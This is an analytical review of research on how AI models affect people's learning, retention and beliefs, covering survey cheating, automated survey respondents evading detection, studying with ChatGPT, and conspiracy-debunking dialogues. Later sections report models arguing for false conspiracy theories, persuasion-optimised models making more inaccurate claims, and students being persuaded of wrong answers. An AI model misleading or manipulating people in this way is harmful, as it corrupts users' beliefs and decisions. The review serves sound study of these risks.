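An assistant makes cheating easier because a participant can paste the whole test into it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to the 712,930 submissions they made to more than 127,000 studies on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68 per cent had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but they had done so in only 1 per cent of their submissions. The top 5 per cent of users accounted for 64 per cent of the cases.

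That 1 per cent is an average over every kind of study, including opinion surveys in which there is nothing to look up. It also excludes the use of other assistants, which three-quarters of the participants used. About half the assisted submissions involved questions of knowledge or reasoning, so people may be more likely to use an assistant on a delayed test than in the average study. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined the keystrokes of 928 people in three Prolific studies. About 9 per cent had submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, and these people scored up to 1.5 SD higher than the others. In simulations, this much undetected cheating reduced effect sizes by 10 per cent and increased the sample needed by up to 30 per cent.

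The share of participants who use AI to write their answers also varies by recruitment platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and estimated that under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific used AI for their written answers, compared with over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it, but so few people on Prolific used AI anyway that a sample of 50 can't show how well the request works. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the answers.

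Records of typing and pasting also can't detect someone who reads a multiple-choice question aloud to a phone. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, about half the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. The threat of losing pay doesn't deter people either, because researchers approved payment for 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

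Some participants may be AI agents. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11 to 16 per cent of those on Mechanical Turk as automated, but no more than 1 per cent on any other platform. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reported much higher figures, with between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failing their tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person.

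The tests may explain part of the gap. A careless person at home may fail a check that a person in a laboratory passes, which would make Chen and colleagues' figures too high. Gordon and colleagues' figures may be too low if some software evaded their detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector classified all 249 trial surveys correctly, but the automated ones came from only five known systems. Gordon also works for Prolific, which made the detector. He and other critics argue in Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) that warnings about AI in surveys overstate the danger and treat separate risks as one.

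The choice of check can greatly affect how many respondents are kept. When Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* screened 11,114 respondents from late 2024, 9,151 passed a set of trap questions, but only 5,745 passed an automated screen. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine automated systems each complete the same survey 40 times. No single check reliably caught all of them, and written answers were the best way to tell them from people. Some ran on a home computer for the price of the electricity, so early-2026 figures showing few automated respondents may not hold for long.

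Automated participants are a particular concern in delayed studies because software returns on schedule, whereas people can forget. If 5 per cent of the original participants are automated and all of them return, but only half the people do, the automated ones make up nearly 10 per cent of the delayed sample. Researchers should therefore check for them at both sessions, using rules set in advance, and report the results with and without the suspicious cases. Excluding people for their behaviour after the conversation can itself make the groups unequal.

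### What counts as an error

A delayed score can rightly include some learning that happened outside the conversation, because the conversation may have prompted it. Our voter may get curious about the rent law after talking to the assistant and read the official guide the next day. If he then knows what a yes vote does, the conversation helped him find out.

| What raised the score | Error or real effect |
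|---|---|
| Looking up answers, or asking an assistant, during an unaided test | Error |
| Software that answers in place of a person | Error |
| Reading more because the conversation made the topic interesting | Real effect of the conversation |
| Using the assistant again in the following weeks, by choice | Real effect, if the conversation encouraged it |
| Studying because the researcher had announced a test | Effect of the study, which ordinary users wouldn't experience |

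Whether something a person learned should count usually depends on when they learned it. Anything people learn before the delayed test begins is part of what they know, and the comparison group is equally free to learn it.

### A checklist for published studies

1. Did the researchers assign people to the assistant and the comparison condition at random, and during the same period?
2. What share of each group took the delayed test? If the shares differ by more than a few points, the study should show how much the missing people could change the result.
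3. Does the main analysis keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who hardly used the assistant?
4. Did both groups answer the same questions, with an answer key that didn't come from the assistant?
5. Had participants already answered those questions in an earlier session?
6. How did the researchers discourage people from looking up answers, and how many in each group did so anyway?
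7. How wide is the confidence interval for the difference at the delayed test? A result of "no difference" is informative only if the interval excludes differences large enough to matter.
8. Did the researchers choose the main outcome and the retention interval before they saw the data?

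## What delayed tests have found when people study with an assistant

In two randomised trials, students prepared a topic with or without ChatGPT and later took a supervised test in which they couldn't use it. In one, students who had been given access to ChatGPT scored about 5 percentage points higher after a week than those who hadn't. In the other, students who had used ChatGPT scored 11 points lower after 45 days. The difference between these results is more likely due to how long the students spent studying than to the longer delay.

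### Opposite results from two supervised tests

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. They all got the same introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use AI, with ChatGPT already open on their screens, and about two-thirds of that half did. Immediately afterwards, the students answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, 204 of them came back to answer ten new questions and write another essay, without AI or any other source.

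Students without AI got 56.3 per cent right on the first test and 49.5 per cent on the second, delayed test. Access to AI added 6.7 points on the first and 5.1 on the second. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.6 to 9.6 points for the delayed gain, so the gain was probably real but could have been tiny.

Contractor and Reyes conclude that about 76 per cent of the gain persisted. But measured in standard deviations, both gains were 0.27, which would mean that none of it faded. The second test had twice as many questions, so luck affected the scores less and they were less spread out, which made a smaller gap in points equal to the same number of standard deviations. Some of the first gain may also have come from cheating. Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor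 and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most 2.2 of the 6.7 points gained. Without those 2.2 points, the first gain would be slightly smaller than the second.

After the second test, students who had access to AI estimated that it had raised their scores by 3.8 points on average, while those without access estimated that it would have raised theirs by 25.2. The measured effect was 5.1 points, so the students with access judged the average benefit quite well, unlike the physics students at Harvard.

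*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a trial with the opposite result. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. A random half could use ChatGPT however they liked. The rest could use course notes, books, databases and ordinary web search, but no AI. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited everyone to a session without saying what it was for, and the 85 who came took a test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 per cent and the other group 68.5 per cent, a difference of 0.68 SD (confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

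The test was a surprise, so nobody could revise for it, and the two groups lost almost the same number of students, 17 and 18 out of 60. But each student had prepared only one topic, while the test covered all of them evenly. If there were four topics, only five of the 20 questions would have been about the student's own. ChatGPT would have had to lower scores on those five questions by 44 points to produce an 11-point gap overall. Students also heard some of their classmates' talks, which could have spread the effect to other questions. Even so, the gap is surprisingly large for a difference in how students prepared one short talk.

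Barcaui also didn't check whether the comparison group avoided AI. Most of the students already used ChatGPT or a similar tool often, so some in that group may have used one anyway. That would probably have narrowed the gap, so it can't easily explain the result.

### Learning less or forgetting faster

Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but did not test either group straight after the talks. The two forgetting curves used to illustrate this conclusion assume that both groups knew 100 per cent on the first day. If the ChatGPT group had started 11 points lower and both groups had then lost the same number of points, the scores after 45 days would have been the same.

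In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students in Sydney 30 minutes to solve three short problems in C. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off. Immediately afterwards, all the students answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code. They answered the same questions again after only two days. The results are for 55 of the 59 students.

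| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Time spent on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Recall straight after | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT users were 12 points behind when they finished the task and 13 points behind two days later, so the gap arose during the task rather than through faster forgetting.

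Hardly anyone forgot anything, so this result doesn't show that the two groups would forget at the same rate over a longer period. The students had just answered the same ten questions, which helps people remember, and they knew another session would follow. They also took the second test online, where they could have looked things up. On one question, which asked them to write out a line of their own code, the share of ChatGPT users who remembered nothing rose from 24 to 41 per cent, while among web searchers it stayed at 4 per cent. The rise was only five people, but it is a reason not to assume that both groups forget at the same rate.

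The questions also mixed general programming concepts with details of the submitted code. Students who pasted in ChatGPT's solution were asked to recall code they had not written, so part of the gap may reflect who wrote the code rather than who learned more programming. Not having written the code can still have practical consequences. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that students who used coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code themselves, were productive but understood the code less well, which made it harder for them to extend.

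People who get AI help with code don't always learn less. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues. In it, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions, some with an AI that generated code. The two groups did about equally well on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later, the AI group was 0.41 SD better at modifying code, although with so few learners the confidence interval includes zero.

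### Tests a few minutes later

Some of the best-known evidence that AI harms learning comes from tests with almost no delay. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had high-school students in Turkey practice mathematics with one of two versions of GPT‑4 or with no AI. One version answered freely, while the other gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. The students then took an exam on similar problems without AI.

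Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, who also reanalysed the psychology-myths experiment, reproduced the published results and recalculated the uncertainty in them. Differences from students who had no AI are in percentage points.

| Version | Practice with AI | Exam without AI | 95% interval for the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | +13.7 | −5.4 | −12.4 to +1.5 |
| Hints only | +36.1 | −0.4 | −4.2 to +3.3 |

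In the original analysis, the exam loss with the unrestricted version was statistically significant. The recalculated interval includes zero because it allows for the small number of classrooms. Bastani and colleagues had assigned whole classrooms to each version, and students in the same room share a teacher and much else, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A common approximation for how much information such a sample contains is

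effective sample = number of students / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of students per classroom and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classrooms. The trial had 839 students in 44 classrooms, or about 19 in each. If ρ were 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 180 students whom the researchers had assigned one by one.

The original analysis accounted for the grouping of students into classrooms, but its method can understate uncertainty when there are few classrooms. Also, six of the 13 classrooms with the unrestricted version had teachers with no classroom in another condition, so conditions couldn't be compared under the same teacher for those six. Correcting for these problems raises the p-value for the exam loss from 0.02 to about 0.11, which means that if the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 11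 times in 100. The loss may be real, since 5.4 points remains the best estimate under the original model, but the estimate falls to 2.0 points when the model doesn't adjust for teachers. The large gains during practice remain in every version of the analysis.

Students took the exam minutes after practising, so the exam can't show what they remembered a week later. The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* have the same limitation. People lost access to the assistant without warning and then tried three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

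| Task | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass that check without knowing how to do fractions. The analysis left out 43 of 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a test before the practice instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

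People who have just lost a tool may give up easily for a few minutes and be back to normal the next day. They may also have missed practice that would have helped them for weeks. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell how long the effects last, so these results shouldn't count as evidence for or against lasting knowledge.

### Asking for explanations or for answers

AI may help people who use it to understand something and harm people who let it do the work, which would explain the mixed results. Contractor and Reyes looked for this pattern by having a language model classify students based on their ChatGPT conversations. It classified 49 per cent of the AI users as mainly working with ChatGPT, for instance by asking it to explain concepts, and 32 per cent as mainly having it write text for them. The table gives each group's advantage over students without AI, in SDs.

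| Outcome | Asked for explanations | Had text written |
|---|---|---|
| Test, straight after | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test, a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay with AI available | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The essay results fit the explanation well. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays on the first day and lost that advantage when they had to write alone. But their test scores fell about as much as the other group's. After a week the two groups were 0.10 SD apart on the test, which is less than the standard error of either estimate. Each group had only a few dozen students, so the trial can't show that asking for explanations leads to more lasting knowledge.

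The students also chose how to use ChatGPT. This can make comparisons between types of use misleading, as the repeated fractions experiment shows. People who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. But people who had the assistant and said they never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had it. Both of these groups had worked without AI, so the most likely reason for the gap is that people who were better at fractions saw less need for help. The same selection could explain much of the difference between asking for answers and asking for hints. Scores on the earlier test didn't differ significantly between these groups, but it had only three easy problems.

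Experiments that randomly assign people to a way of using AI are more informative, and their results are less clear-cut. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, students with the hints-only version scored 5 points higher on the exam than students with the unrestricted one, but the corrected interval runs from 2 points lower to 12 higher. Contractor and Reyes describe two more experiments with immediate tests. Hou and colleagues (2026) found that engineering students who used AI with a structured prompting guide scored 0.86 SD higher than students who studied slides, while those who used AI without the guide scored only 0.09 SD higher. Fischer and colleagues (2025) made some economics students read for ten minutes before they could use an AI tutor. Those students gained 0.13 SD over students with only the textbook, less than the 0.34 SD gained by students who could use the tutor from the start.

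### Study time, comparison and supervision

The three main studies with delayed tests also differ in ways that have nothing to do with how people prompted the assistant.

| Task | Delay | Time spent with and without AI | Delayed test | Difference for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a topic and write an essay | 1 week | About 33 minutes each | Supervised, new questions | +5 points |
| Prepare a talk | 45 days | 3.2 and 5.8 hours | Supervised, a surprise | −11 points |
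| Write code | 48 hours | 16 and 24 minutes | Online, repeated questions | −13 points |

AI users learned more than students without AI when both groups studied for the same length of time, and less when the AI users finished early. At Middlebury, students couldn't leave the session early and earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had little to gain from rushing and some reason to learn. The AI users there spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. In Brazil, nobody graded the students' talks, and ChatGPT users could stop as soon as they had something to present.

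The Tennessee experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues fits this pattern. A week later, the gain from its AI tutor was clearest among students who needed three correct answers in a row to move on, so they had to keep practising even if the tutor gave them a quick answer. But the four studies differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that time is the reason.

Barcaui argues that shorter study time doesn't fully explain the ChatGPT users' lower scores, because they still scored 6.5 points lower after adjustment for study time (confidence interval 1.9 to 11.1). But the published figures aren't quite consistent. The standard errors of the two adjusted averages imply an interval at least as wide as 0 to 13 points. The reported averages and spreads also imply that the difference in study time should be about 11 times its standard error, but the paper gives 4.9.

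The adjustment would be hard to interpret even with consistent figures. It estimates how the groups would compare if everyone had studied for about 4.5 hours, which was unusually long for a ChatGPT user and unusually short for anyone else, so it compares some of the most diligent people in one group with some of the hastiest in the other. Bergh and colleagues decided against such an adjustment because the tool changed how long people worked. If people know less because an assistant led them to stop early, that loss of knowledge is part of the assistant's effect.

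The type of question may help explain why these three studies disagree. The programming students had to recall details of work that ChatGPT had often done for them, while the Middlebury students answered questions about a topic they had all read about. The comparison condition doesn't explain the disagreement, since the students without AI could search the web in all three studies. Supervision doesn't explain it either, because the two supervised tests gave opposite results.

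Our voter has no proctor and no fixed time, so he can stop reading about the rent law as soon as the answer seems clear. That makes his situation more like the Brazilian students'. But an assistant doesn't always shorten the search, since BallotBot users spent longer looking for answers than guide readers did.

### What effect a new study should expect

Contractor and Reyes combined four estimates of their own with 22 from 13 other experiments that compared how students who had and hadn't used AI did on unaided tests. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD. Estimates from the other experiments ranged from a loss of 0.19 SD, for Bastani and colleagues' unrestricted version, to the gain of 0.86 SD with the prompting guide.

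That average is probably too high for planning a delayed test. Most of the estimates come from tests at the end of the study period. Contractor and Reyes mention two other experiments that measured retention, after 24 hours and after a week, and both found gains of 0.41 SD. They don't mention Barcaui's loss of 0.68 SD, and Bergh and colleagues reported a loss of 0.77 SD only after their paper came out. Adding these two losses lowers the average from 0.18 to about 0.12 SD if every estimate counts equally.

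Combining many studies isn't necessarily more reliable, because pooling doesn't remove the flaws of the individual studies. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports the retraction of a 2025 paper that had combined 51 studies and found "large positive" effects on students' performance.

The delayed studies also report large effects partly because their samples are small. With the 85 people in the Brazilian trial, an estimate has to reach about 0.43 SD to be significant, and with the 55 programming students, about 0.54 SD. Even at Middlebury the threshold was about 0.24 SD, just below the 0.27 SD that Contractor and Reyes found. If the true effect were 0.15 SD, a study like theirs would detect it less than a quarter of the time, and any significant gain it found would overstate the true effect by more than half.

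A new study that compares an assistant with web search should therefore plan for a difference of 0.1 to 0.2 SD at the delayed test, and should be able to detect a loss as well as a gain. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD takes about 390 returning people per group, and detecting 0.1 SD takes about 1,570, compared with about 100 per group at Middlebury. The smaller sample is reasonable if the assistant makes people practise or keeps them studying for a fixed time. If people can stop whenever they like, it is hard to predict even whether the assistant will help or hurt. Two versions of the same assistant will probably differ by less, and a study that assigns whole classrooms needs more students for the same precision.

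These figures apply best to delays of about a week. None of the three main studies tested people both right after studying and again a month or more later, so we can't tell from them how quickly a gain or loss shrinks. If an effect of 0.15 SD halved within a month, detecting what was left would take about 2,800 people per group.

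## What delayed tests have found when an assistant corrects or changes a belief

Experiments in which an assistant argues against a person's existing belief have found much larger effects than most experiments on studying. In the best-known experiment, the effect had not detectably faded after two months. But a false belief can last as long as a true one, so it matters what the assistant argued for and whether people could tell if it was wrong.

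### Conspiracy theories two months later

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT‑4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone who rated it below 50.

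The model then tried to talk the person out of the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group had a conversation of the same length with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Because the control conversations were about unrelated topics, the comparison can't show whether a good article would have worked as well as the model.

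In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 per cent after the dialogue and by 1 per cent after the control chat. The difference was 16.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), compared with 12.3 points in the second experiment. Only 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards it.

These differences are 1.15 and 0.79 SD, several times the 0.1 to 0.2 SD that a new study of learning should plan for. They are larger partly because everyone started in the upper half of the scale. Their first ratings therefore had an SD of only about 15 points, and dividing by a small SD produces a large effect size.

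Costello and colleagues invited the 774 people in the first experiment back after 10 days and after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month test, belief changed by 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3, which excludes a rebound of more than about a seventh of the original effect. About 14 per cent of people did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. After two months, people's belief in other popular theories, which they had believed at the start but not discussed, was also still 5.3 points lower than in the control group.

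A professional fact-checker rated all 128 claims the assistant made in a sample of conversations covering 11 kinds of theory, and judged 127 true and one misleading. Because the assistant seems to have been right almost every time, the results don't show what would have happened if it had been wrong.

About 26 participants, 1.2 per cent of the sample, named a conspiracy theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. The estimated effect on their belief was a rise of 6.5 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction or none. That is too uncertain to support the conclusion in Kasra's *Lessons learned*, a summary for health communicators, that the AI did not change beliefs about true conspiracies. Costello and colleagues also report a significant difference between true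 and false theories, with an interval of 8 to 33 points, which is hard to reconcile with so much uncertainty about the true ones.

Later experiments tested why these dialogues change people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The dialogue still changed beliefs when they told people that the AI would try to persuade them, presented it as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. A single message tailored to the person's reasons also changed beliefs. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes another follow-up, in which belief fell by about 12 points whether the researchers presented the AI as a machine or as a human expert.

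*Just the Facts* also addressed a weakness in the outcome scale. The sentence that people rate often includes the evidence they cited, so a lower rating might mean only that they had stopped believing that evidence. Leaving the evidence out of the sentence made little difference to the result. However, people gave these ratings immediately after the conversation, and whether a change in belief lasts may depend on different factors from those that caused it.

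### Theories that are only days old

An assistant arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of human debunking. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when little debunking is available. They recruited 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 who held such views about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment took place within 11 days of the event.

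Half the participants discussed their theory with Gemini, Google's model. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 checked statements about the event, and the rest debated cats and dogs with Gemini. The table shows how many points lower belief in the theory was after discussing it with Gemini than after each alternative.

| Compared with | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate about pets | 7.0 | 7.5 |
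| Fact sheet | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The dialogue worked better than the fact sheet both times, although its effect was only about half as large as it was for older theories. Gemini answered each person's own reasons, while the fact sheet was the same for everyone. The advantage may therefore come more from tailoring than from conversation, especially since a single tailored message worked in *Just the Facts*.

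The delayed surveys in this study asked about later events, so they can't show whether the corrections lasted. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about him. People who had discussed the first attempt with Gemini had about half the control group's odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. If half of the control group believed this, for example, about a third of the Gemini group would have.

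The Kirk follow-up, with 872 people, was less encouraging. About a month later, belief in conspiracy theories about an attack on a church in Michigan was 0.5 points lower in the dialogue group, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 higher. Belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, which was barely significant, but the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after weighting for who returned. Costello and colleagues call the evidence for carry-over to other theories suggestive, which seems fair.

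These changes also may not all have made people more accurate. One question was how far "hidden or undisclosed factors" lay behind the attempt on Trump, and the dialogue lowered agreement by 7.6 points. But the gunman's motives were unknown then and still are, so nobody can mark the answers right or wrong. In the Kirk experiment, Gemini had instructions to argue against conspiracy theories but wrongly told 34 people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death.

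### Rumours before and after an election

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they meet it in full. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested it on 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. GPT‑4o refuted the claims either in a chatbot conversation or in an article it had written in advance. The control group got a conversation or article on a neutral topic, such as making a plan to vote.

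Everyone then read two published articles containing rumours, such as the claim that thousands of non-citizens were registered in Nevada. The voters rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10 straight afterwards, and 4,385 of them did so again in the week after the election.

| Effect of prebunking, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Straight after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours it addressed | −0.32 | −0.20 |
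| Belief in rumours on another topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 |

Both effects on rumours were still significant after the election. The first appears to have shrunk by 0.12, but a rough interval for the change runs from an increase of 0.07 to a decrease of 0.31, so the effect may not have faded. The effect on confidence in the count was no longer significant. After Trump won, Republicans' confidence rose by about a point relative to other voters', which made a difference of one or two tenths of a point hard to detect.

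Linegar and colleagues conclude that the article reduced belief in rumours about as much as the chatbot did, which would matter in practice because articles are cheaper. However, they gave the article to only about one voter in nine, and they caution that the design could reveal only large differences. A rough calculation from the overall standard errors gives a margin of error for the difference between the two formats of about 0.3 straight afterwards and 0.5 after the election. Both margins are at least as large as the effect of prebunking itself, so the article could have been much better or much worse than the chatbot.

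Surprisingly, the prebunking had a larger effect on rumours it had not addressed than on those it had. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance to misinformation. But the test included only false rumours and no true reports of problems, such as that voter rolls contain some people who have died, so it can't show whether people became better at telling true reports from false ones or just more doubtful of all of them.

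### New claims and the missing group

People may accept a correction and still be no better at judging the next claim. In the four-week news study by Rani and colleagues, the AI made people more accurate on the items they discussed with it. Right after those discussions, people also judged new items without help, and their accuracy on these fell by about 15 points between the first session and the last.

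Almost all of the decline was on fabricated items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. On real items it fell by 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. If people had just become more inclined to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen, and there is no sign that it did. They seem to have become worse at telling real news from fake, at least at the end of each session.

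Everyone in the study used the AI, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the AI made them worse. If the accuracy of a group without the AI had stayed level, that would have meant the AI lowered accuracy by about 15 points. If that group had also fallen by 15 points, the AI would have made no difference, and if it had fallen by 25, the AI would have helped. Rani and colleagues acknowledge the missing group as a limitation.

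Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell less. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain why people did worse at the end. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, so tiredness is plausible.

The study also gave people little reason to watch for mistakes by the AI. Rani and colleagues tested their system on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six that it misclassified. Participants therefore discussed only items that the AI had got right in testing, so it was sensible to agree with it. The study of Althea, which did have a comparison group, found no detectable gain or loss on new claims among people who had used the AI. There is little evidence that these conversations teach people to judge claims for themselves, and not much more evidence that they make people worse at it.

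### Why a lasting change may not be an improvement

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells our voter that a yes vote repeals the rent law. If he still believes it four weeks later, the conversation has had a lasting effect, but he will now vote against his own wishes. Researchers therefore need to check his belief against an answer key, because its persistence doesn't show whether it is correct.

Political persuasion can last too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT‑4o's effect remained. The study measured agreement with political opinions, most of which are neither true nor false. A similar lasting shift towards the opposite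 positions would have counted equally as persistence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made, and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. The most persuasive strategy was to tell the model to give many facts and pieces of evidence, which worked 27 per cent better than simply telling it to be persuasive. But with a GPT‑4o version from March 2025, this instruction lowered the share of accurate claims to 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

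Selecting replies for persuasiveness also reduced accuracy. The team trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change people's opinions, then used the one predicted to be most persuasive out of at least 12 candidates. In open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The University of Oxford's announcement of the paper's publication in *Science*, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, describes the pattern as a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

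However, the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. They infer that the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But whether or not false claims persuade, developers who train a model to change minds could unintentionally make it less accurate.

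### When the assistant argues for something false

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared correction and deception directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

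One experiment used the ordinary version of GPT‑4o with 814 people. Belief in a theory fell by 12.9 points when GPT‑4o argued against it and rose by 11.9 points when GPT‑4o argued for it. The 1.0-point difference in favour of debunking had an interval from −1.7 to 3.6. GPT‑4o's claims were false 23 per cent of the time when it promoted a theory and 4.5 per cent of the time when it debunked one, but people were about as willing to follow it in both cases.

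They also rated the promoting version higher for new information and argument quality. A developer relying on those ratings would have preferred the version that misled people, although ratings pooled across all four experiments were higher for debunking.

When GPT‑4o was told to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief from promoting a theory shrank to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. It could still mislead people somewhat by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. A fact-check that rates claims one by one, like the one in Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments, can miss this kind of deception.

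Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and some people may doubt the official answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, which had definite answers. In two experiments, students ended by discussing a question they had been unsure about with GPT‑4.5, which was no better at persuading them of the right answer than of the wrong one. In the first experiment, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time with right answers and 82 per cent with wrong ones, a difference that was not significant.

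Students who already felt sure of their answer were harder to mislead. In their first conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, the AI changed their minds 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Prior knowledge seems to give people some protection against being misled, which supports testing users without the assistant.

A third experiment, with 420 students, tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that gives wrong answers. Some students had four conversations in which the AI was always right, and others had four in which it was always wrong. The AI then argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident in. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

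| | AI previously right | AI previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see it | 38% | 48% |

Students learned which assistant to trust when they saw the correct answers. Without the answers, they followed the assistant that had always been wrong at least as often as the one that had always been right, though the 10-point difference was not significant. Ordinary users are usually closer to the second case, because they ask about things they don't know and rarely find out the same day whether the reply was correct, and some, such as voters, may never find out.

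Neither team could test how long the false beliefs lasted, because both corrected participants before the session ended. In the GPT‑4o experiment, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. Leaving people deceived for a month would be hard to justify, so we don't know whether the effects of an assistant's errors fade faster than those of its corrections.

### Telling correction from persuasion

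A simple model shows why a study needs to know what happens when the assistant is wrong. Let R be how far a conversation moves people towards the assistant's answer when it is right, and W how far it moves them when it is wrong. Both are measured at the delayed test, relative to the comparison group. If the assistant is right in a share q of conversations, then

average gain in accuracy = q × R − (1 − q) × W.

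Studies in which the assistant is always right estimate only R. People who accept whatever it tells them would produce the same R as people who weigh its arguments. The difference, R − W, shows how much people's own judgement contributes.
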